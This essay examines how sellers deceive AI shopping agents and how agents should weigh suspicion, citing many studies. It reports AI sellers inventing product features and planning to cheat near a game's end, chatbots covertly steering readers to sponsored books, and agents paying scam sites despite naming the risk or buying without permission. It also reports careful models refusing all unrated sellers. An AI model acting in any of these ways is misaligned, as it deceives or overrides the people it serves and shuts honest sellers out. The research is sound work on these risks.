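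Keeping the rule secret is a weaker defence. Hardt and colleagues point out that information leaks and that outsiders can often work out a classifier from its decisions. They tested their own approach on review spam from Apontador, a Brazilian social network. It beat a standard classifier even when spammers did little gaming and the researchers had only a rough idea of how hard each feature was for spammers to change. It helped that some features are hard to change. A spammer can easily reword a message, but removing the link to his malware would defeat its purpose. A shopping agent should likewise rely most on evidence that is hard for a dishonest seller to fake, such as independent tests and price records that someone else keeps.

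### Becoming honest or only looking honest

The original model treats every change as manipulation, so it assumes that editing a listing never makes a seller more honest. Later research dropped this assumption. *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?* (2018) separates effort that improves the quality an evaluator cares about from effort that improves only the measurements.

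Suppose an agent flags "Removes 99.9% of particles" because the purifier's seller gives no test conditions. The seller has several possible responses:

- Change the line to "Removes virtually all particles", which costs nothing and leaves buyers with less information.
- Link to a long laboratory report on the small test chamber, which makes the page look well documented.
- Write "in a small test chamber" beside the figure, which is honest but may reduce sales.
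- Pay for a test in a real bedroom, which gives buyers the information they need.

Sellers will adapt their claims and testing to what the agent accepts. *Multi-Level Strategic Classification* (2026) cites a result that a classifier can encourage improvement only if some way of improving is more cost-efficient than every way of gaming. If the agent accepts the vague wording "virtually all particles", very few sellers will pay for the bedroom test. The agent should therefore treat that wording as no evidence of performance, so that a seller who deletes the number also loses the benefit of the claim.

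A stricter standard can help if sellers are able to improve. *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement* (2025) found that a firm that expects gaming sets stricter thresholds, which can lead people to improve instead of manipulate. The honest sellers who wasted money in the earlier example could not improve, because editing was the only action available to them in that model.

It is harder to know which changes are improvements. *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (2019) proves that successfully rewarding improvement requires solving a non-trivial problem of cause and effect. One example in the paper is whether rewarding employees for punctuality makes them more productive. For a shopping agent, the question might be whether publishing test reports makes sellers' claims more accurate, or whether sellers who are already accurate publish more reports. In the second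 case, rewarding reports will produce more of them without making claims more accurate.

### Ways around a detector

The simplest way to game the standard is to make claims that fall just short of violating it. If the agent flags false stock counts, a seller can write "Selling fast", which is too vague to disprove. The detector still partly succeeds, because the experiments on headphones suggest that vague popularity claims influence agents much less than specific ones. Vague claims may still rush a human reader, however.

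A seller can also mislead with true statements, as Kraft did with its five ounces of milk. An agent that checks each sentence separately will find nothing wrong.

A store can also show agents one page and people another. Some stores already treat the two differently. In *Get In, Decide, Prove*, De Valois-Franklin, Bogdan and colleagues (2026) visited 555 merchants' sites with two programs that openly identified themselves as automated. Neither program could read the home page at 105 of the sites (19%), and the share was 29% for retail sites and 43% for travel sites. Blocking an agent does not deceive it, and the study did not look for altered content. But a store that can recognise an agent and block it could also show it a different price or a shorter list of conditions.

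An agent's maker can check for this by loading the same page in an ordinary browser and comparing the facts. Any difference in price, stock or renewal terms needs an explanation. Layout differences are harmless, and a store may have good reasons to send software a simpler page. Stores may object to the comparison because it works only if the second visitor doesn't announce that it is an agent. The law on undeclared visits is unsettled. De Valois-Franklin and colleagues report that in August 2026 a US appeals court vacated a preliminary injunction that a retailer had won against a shopping agent. The dispute was mainly about the developer's decision not to announce the agent.

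Finally, a seller with access to a popular model can privately test misleading pages on it as many times as they like. Suppose each version of a page has a 5% chance of getting past the model. If the versions succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one of 50 gets through is 1 − 0.95<sup>50</sup>, or about 92%. The seller can then publish that version, which is likely to work on every copy of the model. A seller who tries a trick on one human shopper learns much less about whether it will work on the next.

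Switching between models might not help much, because models from different developers can share a weakness. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, gave four models from three developers two listings for the same product, one honest and one padded with invented features. GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash preferred the padded listing at least 95% of the time, and Llama-3.3-70B almost always did. Gemma-3-27B, the most sceptical, chose it 80% of the time when it had one invented feature and more often when it had several. Like the pricing experiments, this measures how much the models trust listings, not how well they investigate them.

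### Reputation as a target

If an agent can't tell from a listing alone whether it is honest, the agent might rely on the seller's record, but sellers can game that too. *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (Lei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) cites research by Luís Cabral and Ali Hortaçsu, who found that eBay sellers who are about to leave receive 44% more negative feedback. A seller who is leaving no longer needs a good reputation and can sacrifice it by deceiving buyers.

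Lei and colleagues built a simulated market in which GPT-4o played both the sellers and the buyers. A seller made $4 on an honestly described high-quality item, $1 on an honestly described low-quality one, and $6 on a low-quality item described as high-quality. A deceived buyer lost $4. Buyers could see sellers' ratings but learned an item's quality only after paying.

Before the sellers acted, the researchers asked them what they intended to do. Every seller planned to cheat near the end of the game, when ratings would no longer matter. On average, 63% intended to abandon a damaged identity and return under a new one, and 43% intended to exploit the early rounds, before any ratings appeared. Asking about a tactic may have suggested it to the model, but the sellers also carried out some of these plans.

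In a second version of the market, sellers could attach a *warrant* to a claim by depositing money, which was $8 for a high-quality item. A buyer could pay $1 to challenge the claim and would collect the deposit if it was false, so a seller who cheated and was challenged lost $2 instead of making $6. If buyers challenge a false claim with probability *q*, cheating earns the seller 6 − 8*q* dollars on average, which is less than the $4 from honest selling when *q* is above a quarter.

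With warrants, counterfeit sales fell from an average of 45.8 per run to 14.0, while total sales rose from 357 to 462. The counterfeit share dropped from about 13% to 3%. Sellers' profits rose by about a third, and buyers' benefit almost doubled. Warrants helped much less when messages warned sellers of a price war. In that case, there were 8.0 counterfeit sales with warrants and 9.8 with ratings alone.

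These figures come from five runs per condition and vary widely between set-ups. In the tests of economic pressure, in which sellers could also talk to each other, markets with ratings alone had 7 to 10 counterfeit sales, compared with the original 45.8. The mechanism also depends on a challenge revealing the truth. This is plausible for a counterfeit handbag but not for an air purifier, whose owner can't see how many particles remain in the bedroom.

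### Penalties without the truth

Yang and colleagues studied a marketplace where complaints are the only evidence of whether a claim is true, and some satisfied buyers complain by mistake. The sellers were AI models that wrote listings from real product catalogues and competed with rivals. Even when the sellers had a fixed instruction to be honest, 63% to 80% of the product features they added were false.

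A simple penalty for every complaint hurts honest sellers, who receive mistaken complaints too. It also goes easy on popular ones, because buyers who trust a seller are less likely to notice and report a false claim. The researchers' penalty deals with both problems:

*P* = *c*(1 + *λr*) × max(0, *D* − *τ*),

where *D* is the complaint rate, *r* is the seller's reputation from 0 to 1, and *c* sets the overall severity. The platform ignores complaints up to the tolerance *τ*, which it sets a little above the rate that honest sellers receive. The factor *λ* makes the penalty heavier for sellers with good reputations. In the experiments *τ* was 7.5% and *λ* was 3.6, so the same excess complaints cost a top-rated seller 4.6 times as much reputation as one with no reputation at all.

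Honest sellers kept all their sales under this penalty, compared with 91% under a flat penalty and 96% under three established reputation systems. This penalty also gave the best overall result on all four models, counting both misled buyers and honest sellers' losses.

Sellers could exploit the tolerance. Suppose 5% of satisfied buyers complain by mistake, the tolerance is 7.5%, and 55% of misled buyers complain. The paper's formula then lets a seller invent 5% of the features it adds without ever being penalized. If only 15% of misled buyers complain, the seller can invent 25%. The method therefore protects buyers less against lies they can't detect, such as an inflated filtration figure, than against lies they notice, such as a missing accessory.

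When Yang and colleagues told AI sellers to exploit the tolerance, the sellers exceeded it and lost their reputations. They present this as evidence that the penalty is robust. But these sellers still misled 24% to 35% of buyers, while a seller that calculated the limit exactly would have misled about 2%.

The penalty alone barely changed how much the AI sellers lied. It mainly reduced the sales of those that lied. Lying fell sharply only when the researchers also followed a drop in a seller's rating with a note suggesting that it reconsider its recent behaviour. A marketplace can impose a penalty, but a seller's owner decides whether the seller's software learns from it.

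### How the law deals with evasion

Lawmakers have long faced this problem, and one response is to choose open-ended standards over fixed rules. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) explains that a rule, such as a speed limit, usually takes more work to create because someone must decide its content in advance. A standard, such as "drive safely", tends to take more work to use, because people must interpret it before they act and judges must interpret it afterwards. If a rule bans countdown clocks that restart, a seller can comply and invent a stock shortage instead, whereas a ban on deception covers both.

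The net-impression test and the presumption that intended meanings are reasonable also make American deception law harder to evade. After a violation, the FTC can issue a *fencing-in* order, which covers more than the conduct that broke the law. Its order against Kraft went beyond the milk advertisements for Singles to cover nutritional claims for the company's other cheeses, so Kraft could not move the same message to a different product.

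An agent can copy some of these methods. It can judge a whole transaction by reading every page from the search result to the final checkout before deciding. An open-ended standard is harder to copy. A developer can train a model on a broad instruction such as "flag whatever would mislead the user", but once training ends, the model responds to similar pages in similar ways until someone updates it. It is in effect a fixed, unwritten rule that sellers may be able to test pages against. A court can condemn a new trick the first time it hears of one, but an agent may fall for the trick thousands of times before its developer finds out. To keep the advantage of an open-ended standard, developers have to collect reports of new tricks and retrain often.

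An agent can make little use of the presumption about intended meanings because it can't see the seller's internal documents, but it sometimes has indirect evidence of intent. For example, if a store hides the renewal price only from visitors it recognises as agents, a software fault is an unlikely explanation.

An agent could imitate a fencing-in order by remembering any seller it catches in one clear falsehood and demanding outside evidence for everything else that seller claims, including claims about other products. This would punish honest mistakes heavily, so sellers would need a way to correct the record. It would also fail against sellers who return under new names. One user's agent rarely deals with the same seller twice, so the agent's maker would have to pool reports from many users, which would give the maker considerable power over sellers.

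A vague standard also hurts honest sellers. Kaplow notes that people are more likely to follow the law when they can cheaply find out what it requires. Suppose an accurate claim about bedroom performance would earn a seller an extra $200 if it isn't flagged, but cost the seller $3,000 if it is flagged by mistake. The seller will publish the claim only if it thinks the chance of a flag is below 200/3,200, or about 6%. If the standard is unclear, the seller may well leave the claim out, and buyers lose useful information. Large companies can reduce the uncertainty by testing their pages on popular agents, but small ones may not be able to afford this.

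A mixture of firm rules and a broad standard seems best. Developers can publish firm rules for common situations, such as a set way to state a renewal price, and promise not to flag sellers who follow them truthfully. They can apply the broad standard to everything else and give reasons when they do. The reasons will help some dishonest sellers game the standard, but honest sellers need them to fix misunderstandings.

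### When the maker profits from the sale

An agent's maker may take a commission on purchases or sell advertising, and some makers are retailers themselves. Such a maker could require strong proof before its agent flags a paying seller but only weak proof before it flags that seller's rivals. Each flag might be correct, and the bias would appear only when someone compared many decisions.

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) measured how far a commercially motivated assistant can steer people. In the study, 2,012 regular e-book readers chose a book using either a search page or a chatbot that ran on one of five leading models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. A random fifth of the books were sponsored, so people choosing at random would pick a sponsored one about 20% of the time.

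| Condition | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Each participant's score is the share of the books they named as promoted that really were sponsored, or zero if they noticed no bias. The detection score is the average across participants. The labels had a small effect that was not statistically significant.

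The chatbots rarely lied, and outright fabrication was only 3 percentage points more common in descriptions of sponsored books than in those of other books. Adding caveats and warnings to the unsponsored books was the tactic most strongly associated with success, followed by describing them flatly. Salvi and colleagues did not vary these tactics independently, so the association may not be causal. Still, it suggests how a biased deception detector could work. A warning that a rival's claims are "hard to verify" may be accurate but serve mainly to sell the sponsor's product.

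How much the steering harmed participants is less clear. They could exchange their book for a $1 bonus, and those the chatbot had persuaded kept their books about as often as the others. When participants learned which books were sponsored, the share who kept them fell by about 5 percentage points. The books were novels from lists of popular books, so steering a reader towards one over another may do the reader little harm. Similar results would be more worrying for loans or insurance, which the experiment did not cover.

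*TourMart* (Liu, 2026) proposed a way to audit steering by travel agents. An AI agent instructed to maximize commission writes a message recommending a trip. A simulated traveller considers the trip twice, once with this message and once with a bare statement of the price, commission rate and extras. In 143 such pairs, a traveller based on the model Qwen-14B accepted a net 11 more trips with the agent's message, a difference of 7.69 percentage points. For a traveller based on Llama-3.1-8B, the difference was 3.5 points and not statistically significant, but a larger sample of 270 pairs gave a statistically significant difference of 2.96 points.

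Liu calls this "commission-induced steering", but the comparison can't isolate the commission's effect. The sales message was longer and more persuasive than the bare statement, and an agent instructed to serve the traveller might have written something equally persuasive. A message from such an agent would be a better control. The study also included only trips that the travellers were close to accepting or rejecting, and it held the recommended trip fixed, so it couldn't detect steering in which trip the agent recommended. The study's matched-pair method is more useful than its 7.69 figure.

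An auditor could test whether payments bias an agent's deception flags by giving the agent identical listings and randomly changing which sellers pay its maker. If the agent flags 14% of the listings when the seller doesn't pay and 6% of the same listings when the seller does, the gap must be due to the payment or chance. The audit would miss the bias if the agent detected the test and flagged both groups equally.

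### Loyalty, disclosure and records

In *An Old Fix for a New Kind of Salesman*, Owens and Law (2026) of the advocacy group Groundwork Collaborative argue that AI agents should owe users the same duty of loyalty that a lawyer or financial adviser owes a client. An agent booking a flight would have to find the cheapest one that fits the user's criteria, not the one that pays its maker the most. They report that people who used Walmart's assistant, Sparky, spent about 35% more than other shoppers. That may partly be because people with longer shopping lists use it more.

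Owens and Law expect companies to object that AI is too complex for anyone to specify loyal behaviour. They answer that companies that can't make their agents act in good faith shouldn't release them. This is a strong reply to a company that claims not to understand its own product, but a weaker one to the practical problem of defining a user's best interest, which may involve quality, convenience and values as well as price. A narrower duty not to let sellers' payments affect rankings or flags would avoid much of that problem. Another objection is that commissions may pay for free agents, so banning commissions could leave people who can't afford a subscription with worse help.

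Bartholomew and Becher, the law professors writing in The Regulatory Review, would start with "algorithmic nutrition labels" that disclose which sources an agent consults, whether it favours affiliated sellers and how it weighs its recommendations. Outside auditors would verify the labels. The professors would also let users take their preferences and histories to a competing agent, which would make it easier to leave a biased one.

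In the book experiment, more than half of the participants chose a sponsored book despite the labels, so labels may not protect users directly. They may do more good by giving auditors and regulators a claim to test. But if a label reveals exactly how an agent weighs evidence, sellers can also learn what to fake. It would be safer to publish the maker's commercial ties in full and show the exact weights only to auditors.

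Auditors and courts also need to know what the agent saw. De Valois-Franklin and colleagues give the example of an agent booking a resort stay on a fixed budget. The page shows a nightly rate labeled as including a mandatory charge, with no mention of tax. If the final bill exceeds the budget, the agent's own log is the only record of the terms displayed when it decided to book. The seller can dispute that log, as can a user who distrusts the agent's maker.

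Other records would be stronger evidence, such as an offer that the merchant has digitally signed, a copy from an independent witness, or the payment processor's files. Google's Agent Payments Protocol already requires merchants to sign the checkout. The signature proves what was in the basket and at what price, but not which claims led the agent to choose those items, and the requirement covers only merchants that have adopted the protocol. Fuller records would expose more about what people buy and consider buying, so someone would have to limit who can read them and for how long. The records would reveal a maker's bias against rivals only if they included the listings that the agent rejected and its reasons for rejecting them.

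## How sure should an agent be before it calls something deceptive, and what should it then do?

An agent seldom has proof that a seller is deceiving anyone, but it can estimate the probability from signs such as a stock notice that never changes or a burst of similar reviews. How high that probability should be before the agent acts depends on how much harm its mistakes would do.

### The decision rule

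Let *p* be the probability that an offer is deceptive. If the agent accepts a deceptive offer, the user loses *L*, so accepting has an expected cost of *pL*. If the agent rejects an honest offer, the user loses *H*, so rejecting has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*H*. Rejecting is cheaper when

*p* > *H*/(*H* + *L*).

This is a simple case of a rule that Elkan (2001) sets out in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*. Under that rule, a bank can rationally refuse a large card payment that is probably legitimate. Costs can include wasted time as well as money, but the agent must measure them all from the same baseline. *H* is therefore the difference between this offer and the next best one, not the purifier's price.

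Suppose the next best purifier is worth $5 less to the user, so *H* is $5, and the agent doubts the line "Only 2 left". If the sale is final and a false notice would hurry the user into paying $60 too much, the threshold is 5/65, or about 8%. If the user can return the purifier and would lose only $4 in postage, the threshold is 5/9, or about 56%. An agent that sees a 30% chance of deception should therefore reject the offer in the first case and accept it in the second.

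The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953) that scientists make a value judgement when they choose how much evidence is enough. We demand more evidence that a drug is not toxic than that a batch of belt buckles is sound, because a mistake about the drug would be far worse. One objection is that scientists could just report probabilities and let others decide. Rudner replied that reporting a probability means accepting that the evidence supports that figure, which is the same kind of decision. Reporting probabilities is also impractical for a shopping agent, because a user who has to interpret a percentage for every claim has delegated very little. A developer who leaves the threshold at 50% is also making a value judgement, that calling an honest claim deceptive is as bad as missing a deceptive one.

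### Most flagged offers may be honest

Suppose 20 of 1,000 offers are deceptive, and a detector catches 95% of these but also flags 10% of the honest ones. It flags 19 deceptive offers and 98 honest ones, so only about 16% of the 117 flagged offers are deceptive. With the same detector, that share would be much higher where deception is more common.

| Deceptive offers per 1,000 | Offers flagged | Of which deceptive | Chance that a flagged offer is deceptive |
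|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 117 | 19 | 16% |
| 100 | 185 | 95 | 51% |
| 500 | 525 | 475 | 90% |

Developers often train detectors on sets in which about half the examples are deceptive. If a flagged offer has a 90% chance of being deceptive in such a set, an offer with the same flag has about a 16% chance in a shop where 2% of offers are deceptive. Elkan gives a formula for this correction. A 90% chance is odds of 9 to 1. The odds of deception before any flag are 1 to 1 in the training set and 1 to 49 in the shop, so the odds after a flag fall to 9 to 49, or about 16%. The correction assumes that deceptive offers look the same in both places, which fails if sellers adapt to the detector.

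Tests on realistic sites leave the false alarm rate uncertain. In *ScamWorld*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) rebuilt 363 reported scam websites and 53 legitimate ones, then asked six recent models whether each site was a scam. The models identified 97% of the scams, and their false alarm rates ranged from 0% to 9%. But a model that raises no false alarms on 53 sites could still wrongly flag 5% of legitimate sites overall. At that rate, if 2% of sites were scams, it would flag more than twice as many legitimate sites as scams.

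A 16% chance of deception is enough to reject the purifier when the user could lose $60, but not when they could lose $4. The same chance would be a very poor reason to report a seller, who would be innocent about five times out of six. The agent needs different thresholds for these responses because each does a different amount of harm when the agent is wrong.

### A ladder of responses

An agent can respond to a doubtful claim in at least seven ways.

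| Response | What the agent needs | Cost if the seller is honest |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore the claim | The claim is uninformative or immaterial to this user | Almost none |
| Discount it | Any specific reason for doubt | A slightly lower ranking |
| Verify it elsewhere | Enough doubt that the answer could change the decision | Time |
| Tell the user | A fact, or a named gap in the evidence, that could affect the choice | A few seconds of reading |
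| Ask before buying | A cost, risk or term that the user hasn't accepted | An interruption |
| Refuse | A probability above *H*/(*H* + *L*) after any useful check | A lost bargain and a lost sale |
| Report the seller | Direct, recorded evidence about this seller | Damage to an honest business |

Shopping agents already use something similar for ordinary decisions. The policy in *RealWorldShop* (2026), a benchmark for conversational shopping agents, has the agent choose at each turn whether to clarify, retrieve, verify, compare, recommend or confirm. The agent verifies that a product meets the user's requirements before recommending it. An agent that may encounter deception also has to verify the seller's claims.

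An agent doesn't need a threshold for discounting a claim, because it can discount in proportion to its doubt. Suppose a purifier would be worth $240 to the user if it performs as claimed and $150 if it doesn't. An agent that sees a 40% chance that the claim is false should value the purifier at $204.

Medicine offers a useful model for deciding when to verify. Doctors often have to decide whether to treat a patient, run a test first or do neither. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* (de Rooij, Lynen and colleagues, 2023) explains an approach by Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer that sets two thresholds for the probability of disease. Testing is worthwhile only between them, because below the lower threshold even a positive result wouldn't justify treatment, and above the upper one even a negative result wouldn't rule treatment out.

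An agent can check "Only 2 left" by trying to put three purifiers in the basket. Suppose this exposes a share *s* of false notices and wrongly discredits a share *f* of true ones. Checking is worthwhile when *p* lies between

*fH*/(*fH* + *sL*) and (1 − *f*)*H*/((1 − *f*)*H* + (1 − *s*)*L*).

If *s* is 90% and *f* is 5%, the agent should check when *p* is between about 0.5% and 44% for the $60 loss, and between 6% and 92% for the $4 loss. If the check takes 50 cents' worth of time, the range for the $60 loss narrows to 1.4% to 40%. A quick, reliable check is therefore better than an immediate refusal across a wide range of suspicion.

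Before an agent reports a seller, it needs evidence of what that seller did, not just a higher probability of deception. Babic and Johnson King (2023), in *Moral Encroachment under Moral Uncertainty*, describe a case in which Canadians commit four out of five maple syrup thefts and Lawrence is the only Canadian suspect. It seems wrong to blame Lawrence on that basis. If four in five new sellers with very low prices were frauds, an agent could reasonably avoid the next one, but a report would accuse that seller because of what others did. Before reporting, the agent should have something like a saved page showing "Only 2 left" and a record that the store accepted an order for three.

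Philosophers disagree about whether such moral risks should affect what someone believes or only what they do. In *Morality Does Not Encroach*, Goodsell and Hawthorne (2024) argue that the moral and epistemic demands on belief are not always in harmony. An agent doesn't need to settle this, because it can keep one estimate of the probability of deception and require a higher probability before it makes an accusation.

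For the five lines of the purifier listing, the ladder gives these responses.

| Line | Response |
|---|---|
| "The world's best purifier" | Ignore it |
| "Removes 99.9% of particles" | Discount it for a bedroom and look for the test conditions; tell the user if the test used a small chamber |
| "Only 2 left" | Verify it with the basket; if it is false, tell the user there is no need to hurry, and report the seller only if repeated checks confirm it |
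| "Free 30-day trial" | Tell the user about the $240 renewal and ask before ordering |
| "9 in 10 customers recommend it" | Discount it and look for independent reviews; tell the user if none turn up, without accusing the seller |

None of these lines alone requires the agent to refuse. But if the stock notice proves false, the agent should trust the seller's other claims less, and all the lines together may take the offer past the threshold for refusal.

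An agent doesn't have to go through the possible responses in order. Even when it is certain about the trial's renewal, it may only need to tell the user and ask. But it can reasonably refuse to pay a new store that accepts only bank transfers, even if its suspicion is only 10%.

### Agents that notice a risk and pay anyway

Agents often go ahead despite their own suspicions. When Wu and colleagues gave the same six models ordinary tasks on the scam sites, such as buying a product or booking a rental, the scams succeeded in 11% to 35% of runs, depending on the model. In 45% of the runs where the agent fell for the scam, it had already named a specific risk. One agent questioned paying a private owner a $150 deposit that the site said would not count towards the rent, and then paid it.

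The agents usually justified going ahead by citing the user's request, and some treated a spending limit as approval for unexpected fees. They were much more careful with secrets than with money. After raising a concern, they went ahead in 328 of 1,433 runs involving payments, but in only 3 of 360 runs involving passwords, card details or access to a cryptocurrency wallet.

Telling three of the models that payments were real and irreversible reduced successful scams by only 1 percentage point. Under the decision rule, a larger loss should make an agent more cautious, but the models may have already assumed that the payments were real. A one-sentence warning that some sites may be scams reduced successful scams by 24 points, and it also reduced completed tasks on legitimate sites by 3 points.

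Whether that trade is worthwhile depends on the same quantities as before. If a scam costs the user the full $240 for a purifier and an abandoned honest purchase costs $5, the warning saves money on average once scams exceed 0.03 × 5/(0.03 × 5 + 0.24 × 240), or about 0.3% of sites. This threshold is rough because the 3-point estimate comes from only 53 legitimate sites.

### When should an agent buy without asking?

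Even an honest, suitable offer may not justify an automatic purchase. In *Preference Is Not Permission*, Shimizu, HtaungKham and Fan (2026) gave 15 people descriptions of a shopper and a product and asked them to decide, as that shopper, whether the agent should not buy, confirm first or buy automatically. The researchers changed one condition at a time, such as the evidence about the shopper's main concern, the return policy, the price or the stock level, and compared people's answers with the decisions of 16 models.

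Even when every condition was favourable, people withheld permission to buy automatically in 37 of 63 answers, and in 33 of those they wanted the agent to confirm first. Across all the cases, people chose "confirm first" about half the time, while the models did so in 4% of cases under their standard instructions. The models had themselves marked the evidence as missing or conflicting in 60% of the purchases they made on weak evidence.

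Under the most permissive instructions, a low-stock notice raised purchases of products with weak evidence by 12 percentage points on average and by up to 40 points for some models. In earlier experiments, such notices barely affected which product agents chose, so they may do more harm by leading agents to buy without waiting for better evidence.

A simple check stopped every automatic purchase on weak evidence. A separate, cheaper model judged whether the product information resolved the shopper's main concern, and if it didn't, the agent had to ask before buying. Under the most permissive instructions, the agent asked for confirmation 181 times, compared with 657 if it had asked every time. Real product pages would be a harder test, because the researchers had written the evidence to be clearly sufficient or insufficient.

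The 15 participants were playing a role, and two were members of the research team, though excluding them did not change the main results. The participants also often disagreed with each other. The study is therefore better evidence that people want different limits than that any particular limit is right.

### Agents that ask too much

An agent can avoid most unauthorized purchases by rarely buying anything. Under the most cautious instruction Shimizu and colleagues tested, agents bought in 34% of the cases where every condition was favourable, compared with 97% under the most permissive instruction.

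Asking questions also burdens the user. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on customer-service and shopping tasks with simulated users. It measured the burden by counting questions and adding a penalty for any that were hard to read or unnecessary. With no limit, agents asked an average of 2.84 questions per task. Limits of one to three questions cut the burden by 36% to 73% and preserved 86% to 94% of the agents' task scores. The tasks did not test fraud, so a developer shouldn't let such a limit stop an agent from asking about an unexpected charge.

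Zhang and colleagues count a question as avoidable if the agent could find the answer itself. By that test, an agent should ask "It renews at $240 after 30 days. Do you still want it?" because only the user can answer that. It shouldn't ask whether the user thinks there are really only two left, since the user knows less about the stock than the agent does.

*When Should Users Check?* (2025) found that agents typically finish the whole task before the user checks the result, which is too late if the agent has made a payment that can't be reversed.

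Even a well-timed question may not protect the user. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 scripted actions, in sessions averaging about 11 minutes. Nobody had requested seven of the actions, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass. One group of 35 people first set a rule for each of four kinds of action: allow, ask or never. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. When the agent then asked about unrequested actions, they approved 67% of them, including 19 of 31 requests to buy the lounge pass. People who had to approve every action accepted only 40% of the unrequested ones.

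The comparison is imperfect because people who chose "never" didn't see the corresponding questions, and no real money was at stake. Some participants may also have decided they wanted the lounge pass. Still, a developer shouldn't assume that asking users protects them merely because they can say no. Yan's prompts described each action neutrally. A prompt that stated the agent's specific doubt might work better, but the study didn't test this.

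### Should agents be strict?

Irreversible payments are the best reason for strictness. A user who can return a purifier risks a few dollars, while one who sends $240 to a fake shop by bank transfer may lose all of it. With *H* at $5, the agent should refuse the transfer if the probability of deception is above about 2%. However, an agent can sometimes reduce *L* instead of refusing, for example by paying with a card that offers fraud protection. That raises the threshold and lets an honest seller keep the sale.

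The same loss also hurts some users more than others. A person who has little money or is easily pressured may need a lower threshold than one based on *L* in dollars. But an agent that tries to infer who is vulnerable will sometimes guess wrong, and may treat competent adults as though they can't manage their own affairs. Strict defaults for large or irreversible payments protect vulnerable people without requiring the agent to identify them.

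Scale alone is a weak reason to change how sure an agent should be before it calls an offer deceptive. An agent that makes millions of purchases repeats both kinds of error, rejecting honest offers and missing deceptive ones, and Elkan notes that multiplying all the losses by the same number leaves the best decision unchanged. Scale does matter when sellers respond to the agent's threshold, because a trick that works once will attract imitators. It also matters when the errors all fall on the same business. If every copy of an agent wrongly judges one honest shop deceptive, that shop may lose most of its agent customers.

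New and small sellers are most at risk from over-suspicion. In a follow-up test by Shimizu and colleagues, the only unfavourable condition was that the seller had no ratings. Two Gemini 2.5 models, among the most careful with weak evidence, bought in 23% and 27% of cases, and Gemini 3.1 Pro never bought. The least careful models bought in at least 93% of cases. If careful agents refuse to buy from every unrated seller, honest newcomers can't earn the ratings they need.

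The decision rule leaves out this harm because *H* includes only the user's loss. In the $60 example, if the agent also counted $20 of lost profit for an honest seller, *H* would rise to $25 and the threshold would rise from 8% to 29%. An agent working for a buyer shouldn't normally risk the buyer's money to help a seller. But it can check a new seller's address, return policy and payment options before refusing, and it should count the seller's losses in full before reporting the seller.

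An agent that rejects anything unusually cheap will also miss some of the best offers, because a genuine clearance sale can advertise the same price as a fake one. The agent should look for an explanation, such as an end-of-season sale at an established shop, before treating a low price as a warning.

Some people enjoy flash sales and hard bargaining, and an agent that keeps warning them about pressure is paternalistic. They should be able to turn those warnings off. The agent can still correct false facts, because someone who enjoys countdowns hasn't agreed to false ones, and nobody can knowingly accept a charge they haven't heard about.

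### What users should be able to change

People's limits differ, so it makes sense to let them choose. In the study by Shimizu and colleagues, a simple statistical model trained on 30 to 40 of a person's own decisions predicted with a median accuracy of 79% whether that person would allow an automatic purchase in new cases. It was more accurate than any combination of instructions and AI model that the researchers tried. But a person's limits for clothes did not predict their limits for hotels well, so an agent would have to learn them separately for different kinds of purchase.

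Asking users to set a probability threshold would probably work badly, since even experts find this hard. de Rooij and colleagues report that health professionals in Rwanda would treat a patient for tuberculosis once the probability of disease reached 52.5%, while calculations from costs and benefits put the threshold at 3% to 12%. One possible reason is that people mind harm they cause more than harm they fail to prevent. Users could more easily answer concrete questions, such as how much the agent may spend without asking and whether it may buy things they can't return.

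Giving an agent a person's written preferences doesn't ensure that it follows them. When Shimizu and colleagues gave models a summary of a person's limits, the models still bought automatically in 11% to 48% of unauthorized cases, depending on the model, down from 39% to 87% without the summary. All 16 models almost always respected an explicit price ceiling, however. Payment software outside the model should enforce the most important limits, so that they hold even if a page persuades the agent to ignore them.

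Some protections should stay fixed whatever the user prefers. Shimizu and colleagues suggest a basic evidence check for everyone, with personal limits above it. For deception, the agent should also always disclose known charges, and should never pay a site it considers a probable scam without first telling the user why. These rules still let adults take risks with their own money, because a user who has heard the warning can approve the payment. The evidence needed to report a seller should also be fixed, since a mistaken report harms someone who never agreed to the user's settings.

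## How can a deception standard be trained and tested?

A developer needs correctly labelled examples to train an agent on a standard of deception, and different examples to test it, preferably ones the agent doesn't recognise as a test. The labels are the hardest part to get right, because a model trained on biased labels will reproduce the bias however good the training method is.

### Where do the labels come from?

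Decided cases are an obvious source of examples for training and testing, because someone has examined the evidence and written down reasons. They include the FTC's cases and rulings by the National Advertising Division, a US industry body that mostly hears disputes between competitors, and by the UK's Advertising Standards Authority, which acts largely on complaints.

Advertising rulings over-represent disputes that someone has a reason to bring. A company will pay to challenge a rival's false performance claim, but has little reason to challenge a checkout trick that it uses itself. Suppose false health claims and false stock notices are equally common, but regulators act on 1 in 100 of the health claims and 1 in 1,000 of the stock notices. Training data drawn from the rulings will then contain ten false health claims for every false stock notice. FTC cases also include few honest advertisements,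 since the agency rarely sues over a claim it thinks is fine. The British authority also publishes rulings that reject complaints, so it is a better source of honest examples.

Consumer surveys, such as copy tests, show what people take a claim to mean but not whether it is true. They are expensive, so most cover large campaigns, and data drawn from them will include few pages from small shops.

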